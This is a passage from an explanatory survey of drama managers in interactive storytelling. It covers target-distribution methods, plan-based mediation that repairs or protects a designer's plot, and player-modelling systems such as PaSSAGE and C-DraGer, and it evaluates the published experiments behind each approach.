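No designer can assign a probability to every possible story by hand, so one solution is to derive the probabilities from an evaluation function, which scores each story. Roberts and Isbell describe doing this by sampling many stories, discarding those that score too low, and dividing each remaining score by the sum of the remaining scores. If three stories score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the cutoff is 0.5, the target probabilities are 60%, 40% and 0%. This keeps the designer's ranking of the remaining stories but makes their probabilities fairly similar, since a story that scores 0.8 comes up less than one and a half times as often as one that scores 0.55.

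Roberts and colleagues used such a target in 2006 on *Anchorhead*, with 90 manager actions. The target had no stories scoring below 0.55 and a spread above that, slightly favouring the best. Because the full tree was too large to build, they built one from sampled stories, and simulated players often did something it didn't contain. When the manager did nothing from that point on, poor stories were more common than with no manager at all. When it switched to Weyhrauch's sampling search, almost no stories fell below the cutoff and the rest were well spread. The manager trained by reinforcement learning to maximise story scores again repeated a handful of top-scoring stories.

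Bhat and colleagues doubted that a target derived from a formula would always match what the designer intended. *Authorial Idioms for Target Distributions in TTD-MDPs* (Roberts, Bhat and colleagues, 2007) lets the designer supply a few prototype stories instead. Each prototype is the centre of a bell curve, and other stories are less probable the further they are from it. The designer can favour one prototype over another and decide how far players may stray from each.

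Aiming for a varied set of stories requires a measure of distance between stories. Jones and Isbell (2014) found in *Story Similarity Measures for Drama Management with TTD-MDPs* that the choice of measure matters a great deal. They tested this in an abstract world with ten counters, where a simulated player raised one counter by one at each of 90 moves. The manager suggested which counter to raise, and the player nearly always obeyed. About 40% of sessions followed the prototype story exactly. In the others, if the target covered only the prototype, a single departure from it made every continuation score equally badly, so the manager's advice became arbitrary. A measure that added up the gap from the prototype at every move did little better, because one early departure kept adding to the total. A measure that recorded only the largest gap kept the player close to the prototype after a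 departure.

As in this world, players in stories often can't undo what they have done, so the distance measure determines whether a player who departs from the plan still gets useful guidance. Adding prototypes also helped a little, because a departure from one was sometimes a step along another.

### Randomness is not influence

Mark Nelson and Michael Mateas wrote the 2006 paper with three others, then published a reply to it in 2008 without them. They agreed that a manager maximising plot quality alone could force the same story every time, but argued that many different sessions can score well once the formula also rewards choice.

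They then applied the same objection to TTD-MDPs. Agency requires that players who act differently get meaningfully different stories, but a TTD-MDP can vary the story even when the player does the same thing. A manager that forces a randomly chosen story leaves the player as powerless as one that always forces the highest-rated story.

The two-ending story shows how this can happen. If the manager could also force B, it could meet the target exactly by forcing A in 60% of plays and B in the other 40%. It could also do so by forcing A in 20% of plays and leaving the rest alone. No players decide their own ending under the first policy and four in five do under the second, but both policies meet the target equally well. Roberts and colleagues did allow the manager's actions to count as part of the story, mainly to handle cases where the equations have many solutions. A designer could use this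 to set a target in which A happens freely most of the time. But the designer would then have to decide how much the player's choice is worth, as the evaluation function already required.

Nelson and Mateas tested how coercive the maximiser and the TTD-MDP manager were when given near-total control over *Anchorhead*. Both intervened about 15 times in a story of 16 plot points. The TTD-MDP manager produced a wider range of stories by varying which stories it forced. Nelson and Mateas blamed the frequent interventions on the formula that both systems used. Raising the weight on choices from 15% to 50% cut interventions to about five for both managers.

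This is good evidence that the weight on choice matters more than whether a manager maximises or targets a distribution, but weaker evidence that the new balance was a good one. The players were simulated, and Nelson and Mateas gave no figure for how much plot quality the managers gave up. The managers also had no hints to use, though Nelson and Mateas expected a real game to rely on them.

Nelson and Mateas thought that forcing the player into one of several prototypes, or a minor variant of one, reduced the player's agency more than using a target derived from a formula that includes choice. This objection depends on what the manager can do, since a manager that can only make suggestions can't force the player into a prototype.

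They also questioned whether targeting a distribution explained the better scores. The two algorithms are variants of the same search. Each builds a tree of stories, finds the best action or mixture of actions at every node, and passes a value upwards. That value is an expected score in expectimax, the averaging search that Weyhrauch used, and a sum of target probabilities in the TTD-MDP algorithm. The TTD-MDP system also had the advantage of a large tree built in advance, while the earlier search had only seconds to run.

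Nelson and Mateas used cached search to give the older search method more time. The simplest version stores results in a tree, as TTD-MDPs do. The version they tested saved memory by searching one step ahead, then two, then three, until the player reached the next plot point, which they assumed took a minute. It scored almost the same as a TTD-MDP manager with a tree of 1.5 million stories and sampling search as a backup. Both avoided the poor sessions that had occurred with the original search.

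### Does replay need randomness?

This reply defeats the original objection as an argument about agency, but the objection is stronger as an argument about replay, because scoring sessions one at a time ignores how alike they are. A high weight on choice produces variety only if players behave differently. Bhat and colleagues worried that someone who repeated many of the same actions would get the same responses and find the game predictable. Roberts and Isbell's survey marks down several systems on replay because the player is the only source of variation. Nelson and Mateas see this reliance on the player as close to a virtue. They cite Murray's idea of a "kaleidoscopic" story, in which players return to find out how acting differently changes events. If the shopkeeper in *Anchorhead* hands over the amulet on one visit and withholds it on the next for no reason the player can discover, the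 player learns nothing about the effect of their own behaviour.

The limited evidence from real players tends to support Nelson and Mateas. In *Exploring Replay Value*, Roth, Vermeulen and colleagues had 50 students play two 20-minute sessions of *Façade*, an interactive drama about a couple whose relationship is failing. On a five-point scale, the students' sense of influencing events rose from 3.00 to 3.41, and their absorption in the activity from 2.86 to 3.22. Curiosity, suspense and overall enjoyment barely changed. The second session seems to have been better because players had learned how to act on the story. However, the experiment didn't compare a more random version with a less random one, so it can't show what randomness would have added. *Repeated Pleasures* (Yoshimura and de Villemor Chauveau, 2026) still describes replay as poorly understood. It cites a 2021 experiment by Gamito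 and Martinho in which drawing attention to the consequences of players' choices led to more replaying.

Language models can write very similar stories when given open-ended prompts. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for 20,000 stories with prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara, appeared in 88.3% of the results, and over half had a lighthouse. These words are rare in published novels and in the training data the researchers examined, but they were more common in the data used for the later stages of training, which teach a model which answers people prefer. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but have not tested, that this later training steers models towards safe material. Each story may be good on its own, so a designer who scored them one at a time could miss the repetition. In an interactive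 story, the player's actions would add some variety, but the openings might still be much the same.

### Museums and training

Nelson and Mateas conceded that a target distribution makes sense when the constraint comes from outside the story, and gave museums as their example. Cantino and Roberts (2007), in *Autonomous Nondeterministic Tour Guides*, point out that if every visitor goes to see the most famous work, the crowd spoils it. A guide can't judge one visitor's route without knowing where the others are going, so spreading people out is a goal for the whole set of routes.

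*Player Autonomy versus Designer Intent* (Roberts, Cantino and Isbell, 2007) simulated a museum of 20 rooms. The curator's model tours served as prototypes, and the measure of distance between tours included crowding. Guides could only suggest a direction or say nothing. Visitors had works they wanted to see, plus three "hidden" goals that they would enjoy but didn't know to look for. Visitors who ignored guidance wandered and took a detour only when a goal was in the next room. The results below are for the version with more goals per visitor.

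| Does the visitor follow suggestions? | Crowded rooms met | Known goals reached | Hidden goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 20.2% | 60.8% | 37.4% |
| Possibly | 15.3% | 59.8% | 35.1% |
| Probably | 13.3% | 54.4% | 33.8% |
| Definitely | 9.0% | 45.0% | 38.5% |

When visitors cooperated occasionally, crowding fell by about a quarter and they still reached almost as many of their own goals. Full obedience cut crowding by more than half, but visitors reached about a quarter fewer of the works they had come for. Obedient visitors did find the most hidden goals, because the curator's tours passed through those rooms. Roberts and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" where visitors follow some of the advice and ignore the rest. The table supports the idea that a little guidance barely interferes with visitors' goals, but the best amount to follow depends on how much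 people mind a crowd compared with missing a painting, which can't be learned from simulated visitors.

Training is the other exception that Nelson and Mateas allow, since an instructor may need trainees to meet a particular mix of situations over a series of exercises. A target distribution meets this need only loosely, because it sets long-run frequencies and each session is drawn independently. If a rare emergency has a 10% chance of appearing in each exercise, about 35% of trainees will not meet it in ten exercises. A manager that tracked each trainee's past sessions could schedule the emergency for those who had missed it.

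## Holding to the designer's plot and repairing it: planning-based storytellers

Planning-based storytellers treat the events a story or lesson must include as requirements, such as the murder in a murder mystery or the unrest in a market where an officer is to practise restoring order. Other methods don't guarantee such events. A trainee whose exercises come from a target distribution may never meet the rare emergency, and a manager that maximises a score can make up for a missing event with high marks elsewhere. In a planning-based storyteller, the designer states what must be true by the end, and perhaps at a few points on the way, and the manager works out a sequence of events that gets there. The player is free to do anything that doesn't break the sequence, and when an action would break it, the manager repairs or protects it.

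The best argument for this approach comes from IN-TALE, a prototype for training army leaders described in *Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training* (Riedl, Stern and colleagues, 2008). The trainee plays a captain who keeps order in a foreign marketplace. One merchant, Hasan, seems friendly but plans to plant a bomb, while another, Saleh, seems hostile but is harmless. The designers require only that the trainee has a chance to observe both men and that the market later falls into chaos. Normally Hasan's bomb, a dud, causes the chaos with smoke and noise.

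An observant trainee may arrest Hasan before he plants the bomb. In real life the day might then end quietly, but the trainee would not get to practise handling a panic. So the manager lets the arrest stand and has Hasan's accomplice Ayad use it as an excuse to start a riot. The trainee's decision has a visible consequence, and the lesson still takes place. However, a trainee who identified the bomber correctly still gets a chaotic market, and might conclude that good observation makes no difference. Riedl and colleagues wrote the scenario to test their algorithms, and nobody had checked its value for teaching.

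### What a story plan records

A planner is a program that takes a description of the world, a goal and a list of possible actions, and finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. For example, consider a story in which the player has to learn a traitor's name from a prisoner. At the start, the prisoner and guard are both alive, and the guard has the key to the cell.

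| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The guard gives the player the key | The guard is alive and has the key | The player has the key |
| 2. The player unlocks the cell | The player has the key | The cell is open |
| 3. The prisoner names the traitor | The prisoner is alive and the cell is open | The player knows the name |

The planner builds this plan backwards. It looks for an action whose effect is that the player knows the name, and finds step 3. Step 3 requires an open cell, so the planner adds step 2. Step 2 requires the player to have the key, so the planner adds step 1. The remaining preconditions are already true at the start, so the plan is complete.

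Whenever the planner relies on one step to satisfy another, it records a causal link, written *s*₁ —*e*→ *s*₂. This means that step *s*₁ makes condition *e* true and step *s*₂ needs it. The starting situation counts as a step, so the plan above includes the link

start —the guard is alive→ step 1

A link also sets how long its condition must hold. The guard must stay alive until he hands over the key, but not afterwards.

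### The player attacks the guard

Researchers call the handling of actions that would break the plan mediation. R. Michael Young's group at North Carolina State University developed much of it, including the version that Harris (2005) sets out in *Proactive Mediation in Plan-Based Narrative Environments*. The manager compares everything the player does with the plan and sorts it into one of three classes:

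- A **constituent** action is one the plan already contains, such as unlocking the cell.
- A **consistent** action isn't in the plan but does it no harm, such as asking the guard about the weather. Most of what players do falls into this class.
- An **exceptional** action makes a condition *e* false after *s*₁ has established it and before *s*₂ has used it.

If the player kills the guard before step 1, the action is exceptional, because it breaks the link that requires him to be alive. Killing him after step 1, once the player has the key, is only consistent. This test is narrow, because the later murder changes the story a great deal but breaks no link, so the manager continues with the same plan. A designer who wanted the murder to matter would have to write a later step that depends on it.

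The manager can accommodate an exceptional action. Here, the blow lands and the guard dies, which makes step 1 impossible and leaves step 2 without the key it needs. The planner then looks for another way for the player to get a key. If the designer has given the cook a spare, the new plan has the cook hand it over and leaves steps 2 and 3 unchanged. If the designer has written an action for searching bodies, the planner may instead have the player take the key from the dead guard. If neither is possible, the planner has to find a route to the traitor's name that doesn't involve the cell.

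The manager can also intervene by replacing the player's action with a similar one that has different effects. Designers write these replacements, called failure modes, in advance. In this case the blow misses, the guard survives, and the original plan continues. In Harris's example, an Indiana Jones story, the player reaches for an idol that would set off a trap, and a colleague grabs Indiana's wrist and warns him.

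As with the killing of Claudius, the system must choose between preserving the player's decision and preserving the designer's plot. Computing time also affects the choice, because accommodation requires a new plan while intervention only requires picking a failure mode from a list.

### Storytellers that never intervene

The Automated Story Director, the manager inside IN-TALE, only accommodates. Its designer writes one complete plot and marks a few situations as "islands", which replacement plots should also pass through if possible. Suppose the designer of the prison story has made it an island that the player meets the prisoner. When the player kills the guard, the manager tries four kinds of repair in order and stops at the first that works:

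1. It keeps every step and tries to make the broken condition true again. A healer might revive the guard, who then hands over the key.
2. It removes the steps that depended on the broken link but keeps the islands, and plans again. The cook might hand over a spare key, or the jailers might move the prisoner to an infirmary, where the player can meet him without one.
3. It removes the islands that depended on the broken link too, and plans for the goal alone. A servant might reveal the traitor's name.
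4. It gives up the goal and takes the next one from a list that the designer has ranked.

If all four fail, the manager stops steering and leaves the characters to act on their own. Until then, it also forbids the other characters from breaking any causal link, so only the player can kill the guard.

Determined players can therefore get round the designer's requirements. Riedl and colleagues also built a version of *Little Red Riding Hood* in which the player is the hunter, and Red and her grandmother must both be eaten at some point and then escape. If the hunter kills the wolf too early, a fairy brings it back to life. If the hunter has killed the fairy as well, a monster named Grendel can eat Red and her grandmother instead. Most players watched the story unfold and acted only when it was time for the rescue. Others made a game of preventing anyone from being eaten, and learned how to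 force the manager to abandon its islands. Riedl and colleagues reported this behaviour anecdotally and gave no count of players.

Porteous, Cavazza and Charles used a similar idea in their 2010 interactive version of *The Merchant of Venice*. They gave the planner state constraints, which are conditions that must hold at some point in the story or before some other condition does. For example, a constraint could require Antonio to sign Shylock's bond before he loses his ships. Unlike a goal, which only fixes how the story ends, constraints also shape its middle. They also let the planner solve several short problems instead of one long one.

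Riedl and Bulitko classify both systems as managers that contain a complete story generator, and warn that a system with more creative freedom may stray from the designer's vision. Accommodation carries the same risk, because the program chooses how the story reaches the events the designer listed, and some repairs drop those events.

### Preparing the repairs in advance

Planning can take longer than a player will wait, so managers do most of it before the story begins. Harris worked on Zocalo, a system that searches the plan for every action that could break a link. For each one, it writes an entry in a policy table with the action, the part of the story in which it would do harm, and a ranked list of responses. The entry for the prison story would list the killing of the guard, the period from the start to step 1, and two responses: the cook's key and the missed blow.

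Zocalo first fills the table with interventions, which need little or no planning, so that play can start. It then adds accommodations as the planner finds them. Each accommodating plan needs its own policy table, because a player who has killed the guard may go on to kill the cook, so the tree of plans and tables keeps growing during play. Some entries have no response, and then the system must either let the plan fail or tell the player that the action is impossible.

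IN-TALE's tree contained more than 2,000 plans. Riedl and colleagues limited it to six levels, so a trainee could force at most five plot changes in a session. At any time, the trainee had on average nearly three ways to break the current plan. Most plans differed from one another in only one or two details.

Such a tree is equivalent to the branching story graph of a choose-your-own-adventure book, in which passages of fixed events lead to choices. A graph without loops can be turned into a mediation tree by copying any passage that several routes lead to, so that each route has its own, and then treating one option at every choice as the expected one. The passages on the expected route, joined by the expected choices, make one complete plan. Every other option becomes an exceptional action that switches the story to a different complete plan. The reverse conversion cuts each plan wherever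 the player could break it and adds an arrow from there to the plan that would take over.

The match between a mediation tree and a graph is not quite perfect. A graph can loop back to an earlier passage, which a tree of finite stories can't do. In a mediation tree, the player can act while other characters are acting, whereas a graph alternates between the story's events and the player's choices. If the player can kill the guard either before or after the cook leaves for market, a graph needs a separate route for each order.

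Apart from timing, then, a patient writer could give players the same freedom by hand. Mediation saves labour because the designer supplies one plot and a list of possible actions, and the planner produces the branches. Riedl and colleagues moved their system from the marketplace to *Little Red Riding Hood* in three weeks. A programmer who knew planning wrote the list of actions in a couple of days, and most of the remaining time was spent on the characters.

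### When the player notices

Intervention works only while the player thinks the miss was bad luck. In *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*, Fisher, Siler and Ware make the main objection to intervention. They start from the account of agency by Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues, in which players have agency when the software supports the actions they want to take. They argue that a player who sees an outcome contradict what the game has taught them may doubt whether they can rely on any of their expectations. The harm then extends well beyond the scene with the guard, because there is little point in choosing a weapon or planning an ambush if swords work only when the plot allows.

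One miss isn't suspicious in a game where swords sometimes miss. If blows normally land 70% of the time, three misses in a row happen by chance about 3% of the time, and five about 0.2%. Intervention can save the guard from one impulsive swing, but a determined player will keep swinging until the pattern is obvious. Harris describes a player who besieges a castle, captures its lord and then can't hit him. The misses frustrate the player, and so does the system's failure to steer the story elsewhere before all that effort.

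Accommodation doesn't contradict the rules of the world, but players can notice it too. If an IN-TALE trainee found the bomb and had it defused, Hasan would often fetch another, because the planner preferred the simplest repair. Riedl and colleagues report that users sometimes found this absurd, obsessive or frustrating. These users could trust that defusing a bomb would work, but they no longer believed it would change where the story was going.

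The objection seems strongest against secret exceptions to a rule. If soldiers take everyone's weapons at the castle gate, the player can't stab the guard either, but knows this in advance and can plan around it. On the account Fisher and colleagues use, an open restriction should do less damage than a sword that sometimes fails for no visible reason. Their experiment did not test this prediction, because people rather than software played the manager.

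### Acting before the player does

Harris's solution to the siege problem is proactive mediation, in which the manager predicts a harmful action and changes the story before the player reaches it. A separate program, called a plan recogniser, predicts the player's plan from their actions. The manager combines the predicted plan with the story's plan and checks for predicted steps that would break a link. It can then change something that the harmful step depends on, perhaps many steps earlier.

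In Harris's example, the player is a secret agent posing as an office worker. In the planned plot, a fellow spy hands over a master key, the player uses it to search the boss's office, and the boss takes the lift upstairs and catches the player there. But the player has noticed that the boss always takes the lift, and decides to use the key to get into the power room and break the lift. Harris's program found five ways to respond and timed each on a desktop computer.

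| Response | What happens in the story | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution | The power room door jams when the player tries to open it | 0.04 seconds |
| Aversion | A security guard goes to stand watch over the power room | 0.07 seconds |
| Disablement | The spy hands over a key that opens only the office | 0.06 seconds |
| Reordering | The spy waits to hand over the master key until the boss has used the lift | 0.01 seconds |
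| Accommodation | The player breaks the lift and the boss takes the stairs | 1.17 seconds |

A jammed door is an ordinary intervention moved to an earlier point, and the player may well recognize it as steering. The different key and the late spy are much harder to spot, because the player never knew what the spy would otherwise have done. Accommodation lets the sabotage succeed but defeats its purpose, since the boss arrives anyway. Harris admits the boss has no clear reason to take the stairs. The player gets caught whichever response the manager picks, so proactive mediation makes steering less visible without giving the player more influence over this part of the plot.

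The method depends on correctly guessing what the player will do. Harris assumed that another program would supply the guess but didn't connect one, and no players tried the system. A wrong guess might do little harm, such as placing a guard outside a room that nobody meant to enter, but it could also steer a player away from something they were never going to do. If the manager can't find a proactive response in time, it can still accommodate or intervene when the player takes the harmful action.

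Harris also lets the manager change the world directly, for instance by locking a door with no character nearby. Used carelessly, this is worse than a missed blow, because a player who opens a book and watches it shut itself will know that something is interfering. Harris relies on the designer to add preconditions so that such changes happen only out of the player's sight.

The Interactive Drama Architecture, by Brian Magerko and John Laird, predicts the player's behaviour in another way, by simulating it. The designer writes the plot points beforehand, and the manager uses rules about how players behave to simulate what this one will do before the next plot point. If the simulated player wouldn't bring about the conditions that plot point needs, the manager adapts the story. In the prison story, the manager might predict that the player will stay in the tavern until the guard goes off duty,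 so it could send a messenger to fetch them. According to Riedl and Bulitko, Magerko's manager works mainly by directing characters to deal with the player differently.

Harris objects that this system responds only to the situation at the end of its simulation. It can predict that a plot point will fail without identifying which of the player's actions would cause the failure. Harris's manager uses an explicit plan, which shows that the sabotage depends on the master key, so it can find the option of handing over a different key. But general rules about players still allow a prediction when a player is wandering with no plan to recognise.

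### Rewriting what the player has not seen

The spy can hand over a different key because the player hasn't yet learned which keys the spy has. Justus Robertson and R. Michael Young turned this into a general method in *Finding Schrödinger's Gun*. They added a model of what characters know to the accommodation process and showed that it could then find a class of branching stories it couldn't find before.

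In the prison story, a player who has met the cook and the chaplain but searched neither doesn't know whether the cook has a spare key, the chaplain has it, or no spare exists. If the player kills the guard, the manager can choose a version in which a spare exists. In *A Model of Superposed States* (2016), Robertson and Young store every version of the world that fits the player's observations in a single data structure. They treat the session as a game against an opponent who may break the story, and the manager switches between versions to give the designer's constraints the best chance of being met.

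The same principle can apply to the rules of the world. In *Invisible Dynamic Mechanic Adjustment in Virtual Reality Games*, Robertson, Cardona-Rivera and Young argue that changing how a world behaves is sometimes worthwhile to preserve the experience its designer intended, but that such changes need care and must not be too overt. If the player has never seen a sword cut through chain mail, a manager could decide that swords can't do so, but every sword in the game would then have to obey that rule.

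This deals with the objection about broken expectations better than a missed blow does, because nothing the player has seen turns out to be false. But players also form expectations about things they haven't seen, so if the guard has boasted that his is the only key, a spare in the cook's apron is a contradiction. The manager also has fewer versions to choose from as the player investigates, and someone who has searched every pocket in the castle has ruled out most of them. A player who starts again may find the key in a different place and realise that the manager is moving it.

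Fisher and colleagues conclude that prediction and knowledge models let a manager intervene "less overtly, but not necessarily less obtrusively". A player who doesn't notice the manager moving a key may still sense that every route leads to the same cell. Whether a designer should make such changes without telling the player is also an ethical question.

### Removing routes from the story graph

In 2019 Stephen Ware and colleagues began with a graph of every story that the rules of the world allow, rather than with one good plot to repair. Each node is a state of the world, and each arrow is an action by the player or another character. The manager deletes other characters' actions until each of those characters has at most one in any state, but it never deletes the player's actions. The remaining graph specifies how the other characters behave in every situation.

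Since the player keeps every action, the manager can protect the plot only through what the other characters do beforehand. Suppose a guard carries the prison's only key and nobody can search a body, so killing him makes the key unobtainable. The manager can't stop the player from attacking the guard. But it can remove the guard's option of walking alone into the yard where the player is waiting with a sword, or make handing over the key his only option when they first meet. The sword always works as the player expects, but the characters may behave strangely, like a guard who never leaves the barracks. The manager therefore also has to avoid leaving them with actions that make no sense for them.

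The method needs the whole graph of possible states, which limits it to small worlds. Thirty facts that can each be true or false can give more than a billion states. A planner avoids this by working out only the stories that follow from one plot and the most likely ways of breaking it, so it can leave a player in a situation it has no plan for.

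## Fitting the story to the individual player: player models and learned policies

Search, target distributions and planning all start from the designer's idea of a good story, settled before anyone plays. If a designer loves slow revelations and writes a formula that rewards them, the manager will give slow revelations even to a player who wants to fight monsters. Yu and Riedl, in *Personalized Interactive Narratives via Sequential Recommendation of Plot Points*, argue that a manager should represent the player as well as the designer, by learning what each player enjoys and aiming for that within the range of stories the designer has written.

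Players can't easily fit a story to their own tastes. Thue, Bulitko and colleagues (2007), in *Interactive Storytelling*, point out that large role-playing games scatter optional quests around the map, some for fighters and some for treasure hunters, and rely on players being persistent enough to find the ones they like. A manager with a good model of the player could put a suitable quest in the next village before the player got there. The case for a manager is even stronger for plot. Someone choosing between two doors doesn't know which one leads to the story they would prefer, so a free choice may take them to a story they like less.

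### PaSSAGE and the five styles of play

Thue and colleagues built a storyteller called PaSSAGE (Player-Specific Stories via Automatically Generated Events). It describes each player with five numbers, one for each style of play taken from a guide by Robin Laws for people who run tabletop role-playing games. Fighters like combat, power gamers like riches and special items, tacticians like solving problems creatively, storytellers like complicated plots, and method actors like dramatic decisions.

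All five numbers start at 1, and the designer decides how much each action changes them. In the test story, a loose version of *Little Red Riding Hood*, attacking a troll adds 40 to the fighter number. Actions the player can't avoid add nothing, because they give no information about the player's taste.

The designer also marks how much each style of player should enjoy each course of action in an encounter. To choose the next encounter, PaSSAGE multiplies the player's numbers by the designer's marks and adds up the results. *Generalized Experience Management* (Thue, 2015) works through a choice between two forest encounters, one in which a traveller is stuck on a riddle and another in which giant spiders attack someone from Annara's village.

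| Course of action | Designer's marks | Score for player 1 (fighter 100, tactician 40) | Score for player 2 (storyteller 100, method actor 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solve the riddle | Tactician 8, storyteller 4, power gamer 2 | 320 | 400 |
| Ignore the traveller | Storyteller 2 | 0 | 200 |
| Fight the spiders | Fighter 8, method actor 4, storyteller 2, power gamer 2 | 800 | 360 |
| Run from the spiders | Method actor 4 | 0 | 160 |

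PaSSAGE compares only the best score in each encounter, on the assumption that players will take whichever course they would enjoy most. Player 1 gets the spiders and player 2 gets the traveller. The choice for player 2 is close. One more earlier action that added 40 to player 2's method actor number would have raised the score for fighting the spiders to 520, and PaSSAGE would have chosen the spiders.

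The designer's taste therefore still matters a great deal, because the designer guesses what an action reveals about a player and what that kind of player will enjoy. The system can also reinforce its own estimate of a player. A player who fights once is more likely to meet spiders, which gives them another chance to fight and fewer chances to show that they also like riddles.

Players may not have one stable style either. In *Styles of Play in Immersive and Interactive Story*, Dow, MacIntyre and Mateas watched 33 gallery visitors play a version of *Façade* in which they wore a headset and talked to the quarrelling couple in a physical room. They identified five styles of play, including "engagers", who took the quarrel seriously, and "performers", who made fun of it. Players could switch styles during a session, and Dow and colleagues warn against treating the styles as types of people.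 One performer got down on one knee and declared her love to the husband while her friends watched. A model that recorded only the declaration would probably misclassify her as a romantic.

### Changing what an action leads to

Thue later described managers like PaSSAGE in general terms, using the Markov decision process that also underlies TTD-MDPs. The player is the agent inside the game. A transition function τ gives the probability τ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The manager is outside the game and replaces one transition function with another during play. Under one function, Annara meets the traveller when she walks on through the forest, and under another she meets the spiders.

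Ideally the manager would pick the function that gives this player the best experience. But there are infinitely many functions, and the manager can't observe how good the experience is. The designer therefore supplies three things, which Thue, Bulitko and Hamilton, in *Implementation Cost and Efficiency for AI Experience Managers*, set out: a list of decision points, a set *T* of approved transition functions, and an objective function φ that estimates how well each option would achieve the intended effect on the current player. At a decision point, the manager applies the rule

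χ(⟨*s*, *a*⟩, *T*) = the τ in *T* with the highest φ(⟨*s*, *a*⟩, τ)

In PaSSAGE, φ is the best score in the encounter that τ leads to, so it is 800 for player 1 and the spiders. The three authors also calculated that the work of writing φ grows in proportion to the number of features it uses, while the work of writing the same behaviour as decision trees would grow exponentially.

In the model by Clerc and colleagues, the manager decides what happens when a player proposes a single action. Thue's manager changes what later actions will lead to, so his account also covers games that adjust their difficulty. In the zombie shooter *Left 4 Dead*, for example, a program called the AI Director estimates how intense the game is for each player. A few seconds after the highest estimate passes a set peak, the Director stops creating zombies, and it resumes creating them in full numbers some time after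 the intensity drops.

Thue assumes that the manager can't change which actions players perform, to preserve their autonomy. But a transition function that sends every action to the same state still makes players' choices pointless. Thue represents the events that Weyhrauch's manager caused directly as a switch to a function that leaves the player only one way forward. Whether players keep any influence depends on which functions the designer puts in *T*.

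### Testing PaSSAGE

In 2007 Thue and colleagues had 90 university students each play one version of Annara's story, half of them the adaptive version and half one of two fixed versions. The students then rated how much fun they had and how much influence they felt. The adaptive version scored slightly higher on both, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. The statistical confidence was 74% for fun and 71% for influence, while researchers usually ask for at least 95%.

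The result looked better in some subgroups. Among the 59 women who found the game easy to follow, confidence rose to 93% for fun and 86% for influence. Thue and colleagues suggest that women may benefit more because typical games are less likely to meet their need for control. However, the subgroup result is weak evidence, because they reported eight such comparisons and had looked at other subgroups as well. If adaptation had no effect, eight independent tests would still produce at least one result of 93% or higher about 44% of the time. These tests overlapped, so the actual figure would be different.

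Another problem with the comparison was that an adaptive manager might do better than a fixed story just by showing everyone the good encounters more often, without matching them to the individual. Thue addressed this in his 2015 dissertation by building a random manager that gave out the same sequences of encounters in the same proportions as PaSSAGE, but without regard to who was playing. Any difference between the two would come from the matching.

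He also tested a successor, PaSSAGE 2, which was meant to make players feel more influential by following each of their choices with an encounter they were likely to enjoy. Thue ran two experiments on each system, using a different questionnaire each time. The table gives average scores out of 10 for psychology students at the University of Alberta.

| System and measure | Players | Matched to the player | Same mix at random |
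| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaSSAGE, fun, first questionnaire | 133 | 5.23 | 4.71 |
| PaSSAGE, fun, second questionnaire | 76 | 4.40 | 5.30 |
| PaSSAGE 2, felt influence, first questionnaire | 91 | 6.82 | 7.64 |
| PaSSAGE 2, felt influence, second questionnaire | 311 | 7.52 | 7.30 |

Matching helped in two experiments and hurt in the other two, and none of the four differences was statistically significant at the 95% level. Thue checked whether the two questionnaires were measuring different things, but the scores of 182 players who filled in both agreed fairly well. He concluded that the groups of players must have differed in some way he had not identified, and that the results did not support a general claim that either system beat its random counterpart. The largest experiment found one of the smallest differences, so any benefit from matching stories to these five styles is probably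 slight.

Ramirez and Bulitko later combined PaSSAGE's player model with the Automated Story Director, the planning-based manager that always accommodates the player. The planner finds ways to continue the story, and the player model chooses the one that best suits the player. Thue describes the results of their user studies as promising.

### Borrowing the ratings of similar players

A designer could ask players what they like instead of guessing. In *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues tested a drama manager that does this, C-DraGer, on a simplified version of *Anchorhead*. At the end of each game, the player rates every plot point they reached on a five-point scale from "strongly dislike" (−1) to "strongly like" (+1). They also rate the whole game and say how confident they are in that rating. C-DraGer averages each plot point's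 rating with the overall rating and stores the results with a record of what the player did.

When someone new plays, C-DraGer looks for earlier players who behaved similarly. It counts how often the player moved, talked, examined things, repeated actions and so on, divides each count by the total number of actions, and compares these proportions with those of earlier players at the same stage. It predicts how interesting the new player will find each plot point by averaging the most similar players' ratings, giving closer matches more weight.

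C-DraGer then searches ahead with the same averaging method that Weyhrauch used, except that each possible future gets a combined score:

score = *c* · *p* + (1 − *c*) · *a*

Here *p* is the player's predicted interest in the plot points, *a* is the score from the designer's guidelines (which include thought flow and a penalty for manipulation), and *c* is the confidence in the prediction. If a future has a predicted interest of 0.2 and a designer's score of 0.7, its combined score is 0.30 when *c* is 0.8 and 0.60 when *c* is 0.2. The designer's score therefore counts for more when the system is less confident about the player's interest. But *c* is based on how sure earlier players were of their own ratings, so it can be high even if the new player has different tastes.

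Sharma and colleagues tested this on 22 people, nine of whom had little or no experience of games. Each played twice, once with the manager and once without, and about half played with it first. The inexperienced players benefited most. Several got lost without the manager's hints, and one asked whether he could quit. But the evidence came from interviews and observation, and the researchers told players before the interviews which game had included the manager. They also didn't compare C-DraGer with a manager that gave everyone the same hints, so the benefit may have come from having hints at all rather than from personalizing them.

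Sharma and colleagues found little support for the central assumption that people who play alike enjoy the same things. They checked how well four sets of features predicted players' ratings. The kinds of actions players took had a correlation of −0.08 with the ratings, the time they took over each action 0.07, and the number of different things they tried in a new place −0.02. The manager's actions toward the players were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.26.

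One case suggests why. A player enjoyed working out a difficult puzzle, so C-DraGer directed a similar player towards it and gave him hints. He found it less interesting, probably because the hints made it easier. The ratings showed that people liked the puzzle, but not that they liked solving it unaided.

### Predicting the rating of a whole story

Yu and Riedl use only players' ratings, not how they play. Their approach resembles collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend books and films by finding patterns in customers' ratings. A story is harder to recommend than a film because what should come next depends on what has already happened. Yu and Riedl therefore ask players to rate the story so far from 1 to 5 after every plot point. If two routes lead to the same scene, the system treats them as two different stories.

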